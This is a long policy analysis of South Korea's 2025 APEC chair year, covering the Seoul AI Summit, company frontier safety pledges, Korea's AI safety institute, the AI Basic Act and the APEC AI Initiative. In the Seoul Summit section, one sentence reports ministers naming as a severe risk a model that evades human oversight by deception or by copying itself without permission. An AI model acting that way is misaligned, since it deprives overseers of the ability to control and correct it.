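# South Korea's 2025 APEC host year and its AI ambitions

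## APEC, Korea's theme for 2025 and the Seoul AI Summit

South Korea chaired the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in 2025, for the first time since 2005, and wanted the forum's 21 member economies to work together on artificial intelligence (AI). It proposed an APEC roadmap for AI, included AI in the title of the digital ministers' meeting, and argued that the region should hold its own discussions of the technology in addition to those at the United Nations. These efforts led to the APEC AI Initiative, which the leaders adopted in Gyeongju on 1 November 2025. The year's other new topic was demographic change.

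The South Korean government wanted the country to rank third in the world in AI, behind the United States and China, and it was already known for convening international meetings. *How South Korea advanced its trade and technology agenda* (Orta, 2025) places the APEC year after three such meetings in 2024: the Summit for Democracy in March, the Seoul AI Summit in May and a conference on military AI in September. The AI summit matters most here because Korea helped persuade governments and companies there to sign texts about severe risks from the most advanced models. APEC is a very different kind of body, and its rules limited how much of this work on AI risks a host could bring to it.

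### How APEC works

According to APEC's *How we work*, members cooperate voluntarily, give every member's view equal weight, and make non-binding decisions by consensus. In practice, one economy can keep a phrase out of a text by objecting to it, and members have no legal duty to act on the phrases they accept.

APEC's leaders meet once a year and set the direction. Foreign and trade ministers also meet annually, and ministers for finance, energy, education and other fields hold their own meetings. Senior officials meet several times a year, oversee the committees and working groups, and prepare recommendations for ministers and leaders. Members contribute only $5 million a year to the central budget, which has to cover both the secretariat in Singapore and projects, so a host that wants something lasting will probably have to pay for it itself.

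The APEC Secretariat's *Guidelines for Hosting APEC Meetings* (2014), a draft sent to senior officials for approval that year, describes the host's role. The host holds the chair from 1 January to 31 December. It collects members' views, drafts a theme and an agenda, nominates the chair of the senior officials' meeting, and presides over the leaders' meeting and nearly all the ministerial ones. This gives it considerable power over what members discuss but little over what they agree to. It cannot even invite an outside guest to a ministerial meeting unless every member consents. The host also inherits tasks set by leaders and ministers, which the outgoing chair passes on in a written statement.

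The calendar is also tight. Discussion begins at an informal meeting in December, the first formal senior officials' meeting follows in February or March, and the leaders meet in October or November. After the first formal meeting, the host has about eight months to get 20 other economies to accept a new idea before the leaders meet.

### Connect, Innovate, Prosper

Korea presented its plans at the informal meeting in Seoul in December 2024. The full theme was "Building a Sustainable Tomorrow: Connect, Innovate, Prosper". Ambassador Yoon Seong-mee, who chaired the senior officials in 2025, explained it in APEC's *Building a Sustainable Tomorrow*. She wrote that two decades earlier APEC had dealt mainly with freer trade, investment and regional integration. The Putrajaya Vision 2040, the forum's long-term statement of aims, had since added innovation, digitalization and sustainable and inclusive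 growth, and Korea based its three priorities on this broader agenda.

In Gyeongju, at the first senior officials' meeting of 2025, Korea showed the programme in slides that APEC (2025) keeps on file. They give both the aims and the specific work for the year:

| Priority | Aims | Work for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | Predictable and free trade and investment; talks on a Free Trade Area of the Asia-Pacific; resilient supply chains; structural reform; a new finance ministers' process; exchanges between people | The next phases of a capacity-building programme; a finance roadmap to follow the Cebu Action Plan; a new agenda for structural reform; a travel card for scientists; a framework for the final review of the 2015–25 connectivity blueprint |
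| Innovate | Digital technology for global challenges; good conditions for digital innovation; wider use of digital technology, including AI | A Smart Mobility Initiative; an AI roadmap; a Digital Week beside the Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting |
| Prosper | Responses to demographic change; help for small firms and workers; clean energy; the advancement of women; sustainable oceans; public health | A mid-term review of the food security roadmap to 2030; a health roadmap to succeed the one on cervical cancer; an initiative on demographic change |

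AI was a modest part of this. Two of the eleven work items touched on it, and the roadmap was mentioned in a single line that didn't describe its contents. Still, a small change to one meeting's name shows that AI was becoming more prominent. In December, Korea was planning a "Digital Ministerial Meeting" to discuss AI among other technologies (APEC, 2024). By the first senior officials' meeting, the title included AI.

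The two presentations also differ on safety. In her December article, which also ran as Scoop's *Building A Sustainable Tomorrow*, Ambassador Yoon proposed talks on cooperation "to enable safe and inclusive use of AI". The word "safe" does not appear in the Gyeongju slides, where the aim is to broaden the use of digital technology. A slide deck is weak evidence, and governance was still on the agenda. The programme of the first round of meetings, from 24 February to 9 March, included policy dialogues on AI governance, digital privacy and cross-border data flows, according to APEC (2025). But Korea was pitching AI to APEC mainly as something to use more widely, which had not been the emphasis in Seoul nine months before.

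### The Seoul AI Summit of May 2024

Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the Seoul AI Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, as the follow-up to the AI Safety Summit Britain held at Bletchley Park the previous November. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a virtual leaders' session on the first day, and ministers met on the second.

The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, whose text is in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Its central idea is that safety, innovation and inclusivity are "interrelated goals" that international discussions of AI governance should address together. The Bletchley summit had been called a safety summit, so adding innovation and inclusivity widened the agenda and arguably diluted it. The wider agenda also gave countries without a frontier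 AI company a reason to take part. In an annex on safety science, the leaders backed creating public AI safety institutes and said they wanted to link them in a network, which might share evaluations, data sets and information about models.

The ministers' text describes the dangers more directly. Twenty-seven countries and the EU agreed that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model with the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such risks would count as severe unless mitigated, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The section on innovation covers AI in public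 services, access to resources for small firms, and energy-saving chips, and the section on inclusivity covers training, digital literacy and help for developing countries.

Six of the 21 APEC economies (Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea, Singapore and the United States) signed the leaders' declaration, and eleven signed the ministers' statement. China sent representatives to Seoul and joined the ministers' talks on safety, as the British government noted in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but it signed neither document. Getting the language on severe risk adopted in APEC in 2025 would be difficult, because China and the nine other economies that had never endorsed it would each have to consent.

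### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the summit's first day. The British release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, names nine American firms (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, xAI and Inflection AI) and seven from elsewhere: Naver and Samsung Electronics from Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France and Cohere from Canada.

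Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four do most of the work:

- The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
- It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitors how close its models come to them.
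- It explains which safeguards will keep the risk below those thresholds.
- It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, where no mitigation suffices, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The remaining paragraphs concern investment in these abilities, internal accountability and openness to outsiders. The text has two weaknesses. The companies set their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and they may change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly.

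### How far they have kept their word

By the deadline of 10 February 2025, six of the sixteen firms had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to a civil society tracker cited in the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Four more firms (Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and Nvidia) brought the number of signatories to twenty.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. Its companion list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories that had published nothing and two in between, IBM and Samsung. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices rather than severe risks from frontier AI. Naver, the other Korean signatory, was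 among the twelve. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts IBM and Samsung as defaulters, along with six others, including all three Chinese signatories, making eight of the twenty.

It is easy to check whether a company has published a safety framework. To assess the contents, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria for how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The scores were low, which the researchers acknowledge may be natural in such a young field. Their more damaging finding is that the wording is often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its promise.

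The promise to stop has fared worst. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company reasoned that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead, and that the old rule gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first because they worried that it made the release of a dangerous model more likely and that other firms would use it as an excuse. On balance they now accept it, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that a company would not keep, but they point out that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

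Anthropic explained itself publicly, as the Seoul text requires, but its new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy at all, which had no exception for competition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June 2026, finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Mistral and Zhipu, now Z.ai, still had no framework sixteen months after the deadline.

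The commitments were voluntary, but Williams and Freund note that company frameworks made under them became a foundation for binding rules in California, New York and the European Union. Part of the Seoul agenda therefore survived by becoming law, a route that APEC does not offer because its texts are non-binding.

### Korea's AI safety institute

Korea also took up the summit's call for public safety institutes. Asia Economy's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported that the government, after studying the British, American and Japanese models, decided to place its own inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state research body, with divisions for policy, evaluation and technology. The safety institute opened on 27 November 2024. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* describes its job as "evaluating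 the risks associated with AI models or systems" and researching ways to reduce them. It also represents Korea among similar institutes abroad and is meant to help Korean AI companies compete and expand overseas.

The institute had that last task from the start. At the launch, its first director, Kim Myung-joo, stressed that it was not a regulator and told its consortium of 24 companies and research bodies that they would work together to keep safety rules from becoming obstacles. The same report, Asia Economy's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation*, also mentions a staff shortage and limits that came with being part of a larger body.

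The shortage remained two years later. In September 2026 the institute had six people doing technical evaluations, according to *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026), which also reported calls to strengthen Korea's evaluation capacity. Britain had 200 and the United States 34, according to 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026), and Korea's budget and computing power were also far smaller. Even if the countries count evaluators differently, six is very few for a government that wants to rank third in the world in AI.

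The institute has nonetheless become more active. In June 2026 it signed an agreement with OpenAI on the safety of frontier models, according to 박 (2026) in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*. The same week, 이 (2026) reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that the institute would gradually publish the model evaluations it had kept private since its launch. In October it held its first joint technical workshop with its Japanese counterpart, a two-day event for 30 people, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. By November, Kim's own concern was domestic. He argued in an interview in 김's *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다* (2026) that a state that moves its people into an AI society owes them somewhere to take the new worries that come with it.

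### The top-three target under Yoon

South Korea has combined AI safety with industrial ambition since at least the spring of 2024. On 9 April, six weeks before the Seoul AI Summit, President Yoon chaired a meeting on semiconductors and unveiled an "AI Semiconductor Initiative", with nine technological tasks meant to lift Korea into the world's top three in AI. An official in his office told Asia Economy that AI safety was one of the initiative's key focuses, and linked the plan for a safety institute to the initiative. On this view, a leading AI power has to be good at safety technology, among other things.

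In September 2024 Yoon launched and chaired a National AI Committee to steer policy across the ministries and pursue the top-three target. He declared martial law on 3 December, less than ten weeks after the committee's launch and six days after the safety institute opened.

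## Political crisis, host-year preparations and the AI Basic Act

Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours. The National Assembly voted it down before dawn on 4 December 2024, but the crisis continued through the first five months of Korea's host year. Three acting presidents served before voters elected a new president, and APEC's meetings went ahead throughout.

| Date | In Korean politics | In APEC |
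|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2024 | Yoon declares martial law | Korea presents its theme to senior officials in Seoul that month |
| 14 December | The Assembly impeaches Yoon; Prime Minister Han Duck-soo becomes acting president | Korea is about to take the chair from Peru |
| 27 December | The Assembly impeaches Han; Finance Minister Choi Sang-mok takes over | Five days remain before Korea's year begins |
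| 15 January 2025 | Investigators arrest Yoon | The first formal round of meetings is almost six weeks away |
| 24 March | The Constitutional Court reinstates Han | The first round, in Gyeongju, ended on 9 March |
| 4 April | The Court removes Yoon from office | Officials are preparing the second round, in Jeju |
| 1–2 May | Han and Choi resign; Education Minister Lee Ju-ho becomes acting president | Senior officials, education ministers and trade ministers meet in Jeju by 16 May |
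| 3 June | Lee Jae-myung wins the election and takes office the next day | The leaders' meeting is five months away |

### What the crisis disrupted

South Korea had no working president for almost six months. A president would normally have used that time to court the other APEC leaders, but none of the caretakers could promise them that he would still be in office for the autumn summit.

The leadership vacancy also came at a bad time for trade. On 2 April 2025, two days before the Court removed Yoon, President Trump announced a 25% tariff on Korean goods. Caretaker ministers opened talks in Washington later that month but left the big decisions to the next government, which agreed a 15% rate on 30 July. Japan, which had a prime minister the whole time, settled at the same rate only eight days earlier, so the vacancy probably did Korea little harm.

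The political crisis's effect on the venues is harder to judge. In September the organisers moved the leaders' banquet from a new hall at the Gyeongju National Museum to a hotel. Months of caretaker government can't have helped, but one late venue change is weak evidence that it did much harm to the preparations.

### What held

Work below the leaders' level barely changed. Ambassador Yoon Seong-mee chaired the senior officials' meetings both in Jeju in May, less than three weeks before the election, and in Gyeongju on 27 October. According to APEC (2025), the theme was the same at that last meeting, and the officials were still discussing the two proposals Korea had brought to Jeju, on AI and demographic change.

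The APEC AI Initiative already had its name and an outline by the time senior officials met in Jeju, so President Lee inherited it and could at most reshape it. The officials reviewed the results of that spring's ministerial meetings on oceans and human resources, then turned to what Korea wanted from the leaders' meeting. APEC (2025) describes the initiative as a regional approach to using AI for "inclusive and sustainable growth" through a shared outlook, capacity building, and investment in sustainable AI infrastructure. Korea also raised AI at the trade ministers' meeting on 15 and 16 May. Financial News' *Lee Proposes 'AI Initiative'* (2025) reports that Lee later told business leaders that Korea had presented the use of AI in customs administration at that meeting and laid the groundwork for cooperation on technology and standards.

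The May summary of the initiative covers growth, skills and infrastructure, but not severe risks. The summary is a press release, which leaves a lot out, but it is consistent with the slides from that winter. Korea had a caretaker president on both occasions, so the change of government can't explain the shift away from the safety concerns of the Seoul summit.

Lee changed how Korea runs AI policy at home. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's review *韓国李政権の科学技術政策* (2026) notes that Yoon's presidential AI committee mostly gave advice and was weak at coordinating ministries. Lee gave its successor authority over AI policy across the government, created a senior post for AI in the presidential office, and made the science minister a deputy prime minister. He kept Yoon's target of ranking third in the world in AI.

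Lee also drew on the crisis in the same October speech, citing the previous winter's protests, when crowds waved coloured light sticks against martial law, as proof that unity gets a country through hard times. South Korea, whose instability had worried its guests at the start of the year, could now present itself as an example of democratic recovery, though this affected the summit's tone more than its contents.

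### How the AI Basic Act passed

On 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching Yoon and one day before impeaching the acting president, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The vote was 260 to 1 with 3 abstentions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. "Basic" here means that the act is a framework law, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, titles its English translation *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

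Lawmakers had reached agreement on the Act before the crisis. They introduced the first bill in July 2020, according to the OECD (2026). *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. It is a participant's account, since Park, a law professor, advised the science ministry against copying the EU's AI Act in 2021 and now sits on the presidential AI council. A merged bill passed a subcommittee in February 2023 but lapsed when that Assembly's term ended, because civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected to a clause that would have allowed AI first and regulated it later. The next Assembly dropped the clause and merged 19 new bills. Its science committee unanimously approved the result on 26 November 2024, a week before martial law, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial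 Intelligence* (2024).

Both main parties backed the act. The official reason, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*, was that Korea needed a law both to compete in AI and to make people trust it. Park's less flattering explanation is that the science ministry wanted a law quickly and wanted authority over AI before other ministries claimed it, so it combined support for industry with rules for industry in one bill, giving each camp something to vote for. Lawmakers also liked the idea of being first. *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentions narrower remaining disputes over which body would enforce the law and how far it should reach. The culture ministry had raised the idea of requiring companies to store or disclose their training data, but the final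 text contains no such rule.

The political crisis may have added to the rush to pass the AI Basic Act. On 17 December 2024, three days after the impeachment, the chair of the judiciary committee urged colleagues to pass the bill despite its flaws and fix them later. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 and had a year to write the detailed rules.

### What the Act covers

Most of the Act promotes AI. The English contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) has 17 articles on technology and industry and ten on ethics and trust. Six of those ten, Articles 31 to 36, contain the duties of companies. Article 12 gives the AI safety institute a legal basis.

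The AI Basic Act defines its terms broadly. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) summarises the definition of AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning, perception, judgement and understanding language. Generative AI imitates the structure and features of its input data to produce text, images, sound or video. High-impact AI is AI that may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights and that operates in an area listed in the law. The list covers energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric data in criminal investigations, decisions such as hiring and lending, transport, public services and the assessment of pupils. The government can add areas by decree.

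The law regulates two kinds of business: those that develop and provide AI, and those that offer products or services using AI from a developer. One company can be both. A "user" is anyone who receives such a product or service, and users have no duties. The Act bans no uses of AI outright, unlike the EU's. This is what it asks of companies, drawing on the statute and on Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a Korean law firm's guide to the decree:

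| Duty | Who has it | What the company has to do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Providers of high-impact or generative AI | Tell users in advance that the service runs on such AI | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| Labelling | Providers of generative AI | Mark the output as AI-generated | Corrective order |
| High-impact AI | Providers of AI in the listed areas | Check whether the AI counts as high-impact; if so, manage risks, explain results, protect users, assign human supervisors and keep records for five years | Corrective order |
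| Impact assessment | Providers of high-impact AI | Try to assess effects on fundamental rights beforehand | None |
| Safety of the largest systems | Providers of AI above the compute threshold | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, monitor accidents and report to the science minister | Corrective order |
| Local representative | Large foreign providers with no office in Korea | Appoint someone in Korea to deal with the ministry | Fine of up to 30 million won |

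A company that ignores a corrective order can also face a fine. Under the decree, companies can mark ordinary output with either a visible or audible label or a machine-readable watermark, though Park notes that a watermark needs at least one visible or audible notice as well. A deepfake needs a label that people can clearly recognise. Companies are exempt from some or all of these requirements where the use of AI is obvious or purely internal, and labels on artworks can be discreet.

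The compute threshold in the AI Basic Act reflects the influence of the Seoul summit. Park places Article 32 in line with the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and the safety institute drafted the guideline for it. To fall under the article, a system must have taken at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. It must also use state-of-the-art technology and be capable of broad and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. According to Park, no Korean model reached the threshold in early 2026, while estimates put xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10²⁶. So the Act's strictest safety rule applied to a few American companies and no Korean ones. Park also doubts that training compute is the right measure, since models now gain much of their ability from computation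 while they run.

A foreign provider needs a representative if its revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, if its AI revenue was at least 10 billion won, or if it averaged more than a million Korean users a day in the last three months of that year. A provider that has previously been fined under the Act also needs one.

The penalties are tiny for companies of that size. Thirty million won, about $20,000, is 0.003% of 1 trillion won in annual turnover. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* puts the EU's top fine at 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For the same company, that would be 70 billion won. The Korean law has to rely on firms that want to comply or that want government customers, because public bodies give priority to high-impact products that have undergone an impact assessment.

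### A hiring tool under the Act

Park considers a chain of four parties. A software company builds an AI tool that screens job applications, a start-up resells it unchanged, a retailer uses it to hire staff, and someone applies for a job.

The software company first checks whether its tool is high-impact, and can ask the ministry if it isn't sure. Hiring is on the statutory list of high-impact uses, but under the ministry's guideline only fully automated hiring qualifies. If the retailer's managers make the hiring decisions, the tool is probably not high-impact, and most of the duties would not apply.

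If the tool rejects people by itself, the software company needs a risk management plan and has to be able to explain, as far as is technically feasible, the result, the main criteria behind it and the kind of data the tool learned from. It must also name the people who supervise the system and post the main points of its plans on its website or at its premises. The start-up has many of the same duties, even though it hasn't changed the software. Both have to tell the "user" that the service runs on high-impact AI.

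But the ministry interprets "user" in the Act to mean the retailer that bought the tool. The Act therefore protects the retailer, which has no duties under the high-impact rules even when it uses the tool to reject applicants. The applicant is an "affected person", and the only provision covering affected persons is the impact assessment, which providers only have to try to carry out. Under the EU's law, the retailer would have duties towards the applicant.

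The ministry chose this reading deliberately because it worried about burdening every business that uses AI. It narrowed the Act through rules and guidelines instead of asking the Assembly to amend it. Its guideline also recommends considering affected persons, but Park finds no basis for that recommendation in the statute. Park thinks the natural reading of the text would bring the retailer back into scope. Courts could adopt that reading because the guidelines don't bind them, so a company that follows the ministry's advice can't be certain that it is complying with the law.

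### In force since January 2026

In April 2025, two weeks after the Court removed Yoon, a lawmaker proposed delaying enforcement of the AI Basic Act by three years. The bill failed in committee. The ministry denied in July that it had decided on any such delay, and the Human Rights Commission warned against one in September. The Act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026. Korea was the second, after the EU, to pass a general AI law, but the first to have one fully in force, because the EU is phasing in its own.

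In practice, companies got much of the delay anyway. The ministry announced a grace period of at least one year, during which it runs a help desk for companies, imposes no fines and investigates only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026) reported in October 2026 that this preference for guidance over punishment was drawing attention abroad as a model. The praise came from Amazon Web Services, which sells computing to AI companies and has a commercial interest in light regulation.

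The Assembly had begun amending the Act before it took effect, though none of the changes tightened the duties on companies. On 30 December 2025 it passed a revision that merged nine bills. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly* describes it as a bipartisan effort to spread AI in the public sector and make it more accessible to vulnerable groups. The revision also gave Lee's renamed presidential committee a legal basis, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). Rules requiring public bodies to consider AI products before others took effect on 21 July 2026, as 이 reported. A further amendment, passed in October, requires government-funded projects to share their AI training data through a central hub, 이 explains.

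Lawmakers introduced nine more amendments to the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, some of which would tighten its rules, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One, from the conservative opposition, would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Apart from Article 32, nothing now in the Act is as close to the concerns raised at the Seoul summit. Another would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and a third would count AI that assigns or manages workers as high-impact. Others would loosen the rules, for example by lifting the labelling duty where AI only corrected colours or filled in a background.

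### Objections and replies

Start-ups complain of a burden that they don't understand and haven't prepared for. They have a point, because in the hiring example a small reseller takes on duties for the benefit of a client that may be much larger and knows far better how it uses the tool. American software companies had a related worry, and in October 2025 their trade group, the Business Software Alliance, asked the ministry to specify which duties belong to developers and which to the businesses that deploy their systems.

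Civil society groups think the law does too little. Four of them, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, had campaigned for bans on some uses of AI, as in Europe. The day after the Act took effect, they said it disregarded citizens' safety and human rights. Under the Act, a job applicant, for example, may never learn that a machine made the hiring decision.

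In response to companies, the ministry says the Act follows a principle of "minimum necessary regulation" and exists mainly to promote the industry. It also says that hardly any current use of AI counts as high-impact, apart from fully self-driving cars, because the rules are meant for future risks. That should reassure start-ups, but the ministry is also conceding the other side's complaint that the duties written to protect people's lives and rights apply to almost nothing for now.

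The presidential council has come closer to admitting a fault. In its action plan, finalised in February 2026, it directs the ministry to replace "user" with "affected person" as the party the law protects, and to divide duties properly among developers, distributors and deployers. The first change is close to what the civic groups want and the second would help the start-ups, so the two camps' demands conflict less than their rhetoric suggests. They still disagree about how strict the rules should be once it is clear whom they bind. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon did not settle that question when he promised in October 2025 to revise the Act to promote industry while building a safe and trustworthy AI ecosystem (Financial News, *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon*, 2025).

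On 6 November 2026 the council decided that ministries should amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, and that defence and security, which the Act excludes, should have separate legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said the aim was consistency, so that companies can predict the rules and citizens can feel safe (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*).

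Ten days later Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at one of Korea's largest firms, told an audience in Seoul that it was still unclear who has which duties. Kang also said, 김 reported, that there is no adequate procedure for deciding who is liable or for compensating the victim when an AI system acts on its own and causes an accident. The drafters of 2024 had hardly considered this problem. The grace period could end as early as 22 January 2027, less than ten weeks after the speech.

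## What APEC agreed on AI in Incheon and Gyeongju

While the science ministry was writing the rules for the AI Basic Act, it was also seeking agreement on AI from the 20 other APEC economies, which it could not bind. The first result came in Incheon on 4 August 2025, two months after President Lee took office, when Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon chaired APEC's first Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting.

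### The Incheon statement

All 21 economies took part. The United States sent Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, and China and Japan sent vice ministers. Officials had been working on the joint statement since February, according to Asia Business Daily's *Adoption of Asia-Pacific AI and Digital Ministerial Declaration for Sustainable Growth* (2025), so drafting continued through the months of caretaker government.

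Most of the statement, which APEC (2025) published the same day, concerns growth, connectivity and skills. In its last main section, "Creating a Safe, Secure and Reliable Digital and AI Ecosystem", the ministers called "safety, security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" key to the benefits of digitalization. They also wanted risk management strategies against digital threats and supported more work on trust, safety and fairness in the use of AI.

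The ministers used "safety" more narrowly than governments had at the Seoul AI Summit. Asia Business Daily reported that their session on safety dealt with deepfakes and misinformation. Hong Kong's technology minister called for safe and responsible adoption of AI, according to *Sun Dong attends APEC AI meeting* (2025). APEC (2025) describes talks on making AI systems "safe, broadly beneficial and trusted across borders". The statement contains nothing about frontier models, tests of dangerous abilities or thresholds for severe risk.

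The next day Kratsios spoke at a forum that Korea and the World Bank held alongside the meeting. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) offered APEC economies packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications, with federal loans, guarantees and equity investments to help pay for them. He said he wanted to discuss technology that was ready for use, not what might arise tomorrow. He also said each economy could follow "the European model of fear and overregulation" and fall behind, or make a deal. Korea's own AI Basic Act was due to take effect less than six months after the speech.

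### The text of the AI Initiative

The leaders adopted the APEC AI Initiative in Gyeongju on 1 November. It has six numbered paragraphs, which APEC (2025) keeps in its database of meeting documents. The leaders set themselves three objectives: to promote growth through AI innovation and "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems for all", to help every member take part through cooperation and training, and to encourage energy-efficient technology and investment in resilient infrastructure. Three goals follow, with twelve actions:

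| Goal | Action | What the leaders want to encourage |
|---|---|---|
| AI transformation | Voluntary review | Economies assess their own readiness for AI and its impact |
| | Stakeholder collaboration | Cross-border partnerships between governments and firms, especially small ones; joint research |
| | Policy exchange | Voluntary sharing of policies and good practice |
| | Secure and reliable adoption | More work on security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability |
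| AI capacity | Public sector | AI tools in public services; training for officials |
| | Private sector | AI suited to each industry; digital skills in firms |
| | Workforce | Lifelong learning, retraining and help for workers in the transition |
| | Consumers | Basic digital literacy; awareness of responsible use |
| | Regional cooperation | Smaller gaps between economies; use of local languages and cultures; Korea's AI center |
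| Infrastructure | Public policy | Affordable, secure networks and energy-efficient data infrastructure |
| | Private sector | Voluntary investment; AI to manage energy systems |
| | Investment collaboration | Talks with business on expanding investment, including public–private partnerships |

The readiness reviews could help a government that doesn't know how prepared its economy is. But the leaders didn't set common questions or a deadline, or require members to publish their results, so members may not be able to compare them.

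Two APEC bodies, the Digital Economy Steering Group and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group, will meet jointly each year to review progress. The steering group will then report to senior officials. A final review will follow in 2030, when Singapore is due to host APEC.

The Initiative has no targets, indicators or budget, so it is hard to see what the reviewers will measure, and a member can report almost any activity as progress. Non-binding APEC texts can be more specific. That same week, in APEC's *Joint Ministerial Statement* (2025), the foreign and trade ministers endorsed a plan to make doing business in the region 20% easier by 2035. They may miss that target, but it will be possible to check whether they met it.

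### A center that APEC "acknowledges"

The only new institution in the Initiative is an Asia-Pacific AI Center, which Korea will fund and run independently. The leaders "acknowledge Korea's decision as host economy to establish" the center, which will work on training, innovation and information sharing. Son (2025), in *South Korean President Lee vows to sustain proactive initiatives to foster peace*, reports that Lee told the leaders the center would support cooperation on AI policy and narrow the gap between members.

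The leaders "acknowledged" Korea's AI center, which is about the weakest endorsement a diplomatic text can give. They also acknowledged "similar initiatives and efforts of other economies" in the same sentence, so Korea's center has no special standing. In their joint statement, the ministers used the warmer verb "welcome" for a center for paperless trade, which carries APEC's name, unlike the AI center.

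Members therefore do not have to give the center money, staff or data, but they also cannot veto its programme. Korea would not need the other 20 economies to agree, for example, if it wanted to use the center to teach officials from the region how to test AI models for dangerous abilities.

### What is missing since Seoul

The Seoul Declaration linked three goals, safety, innovation and inclusivity, but the APEC AI Initiative names only innovation. The Initiative does not contain the words "safe", "safety", "inclusive", "risk", "governance" or "regulation", and it uses "frontier" only in the phrase "new frontiers for innovation". The Korea Times (2025) reported that the Initiative would promote "safe, human-centered systems", but the leaders used "human-centered" only to describe their policies on work, education and training.

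In the Gyeongju Declaration (APEC, 2025, copy on the Japanese foreign ministry's website), the leaders endorsed the Initiative and promised to strengthen trust in the "digital and AI ecosystem". They mentioned AI in connection with trade procedures, the creative industries, energy and health. The declaration also doesn't use the word "safe" about AI. The word occurs twice, about havens for corrupt officials and about natural disasters.

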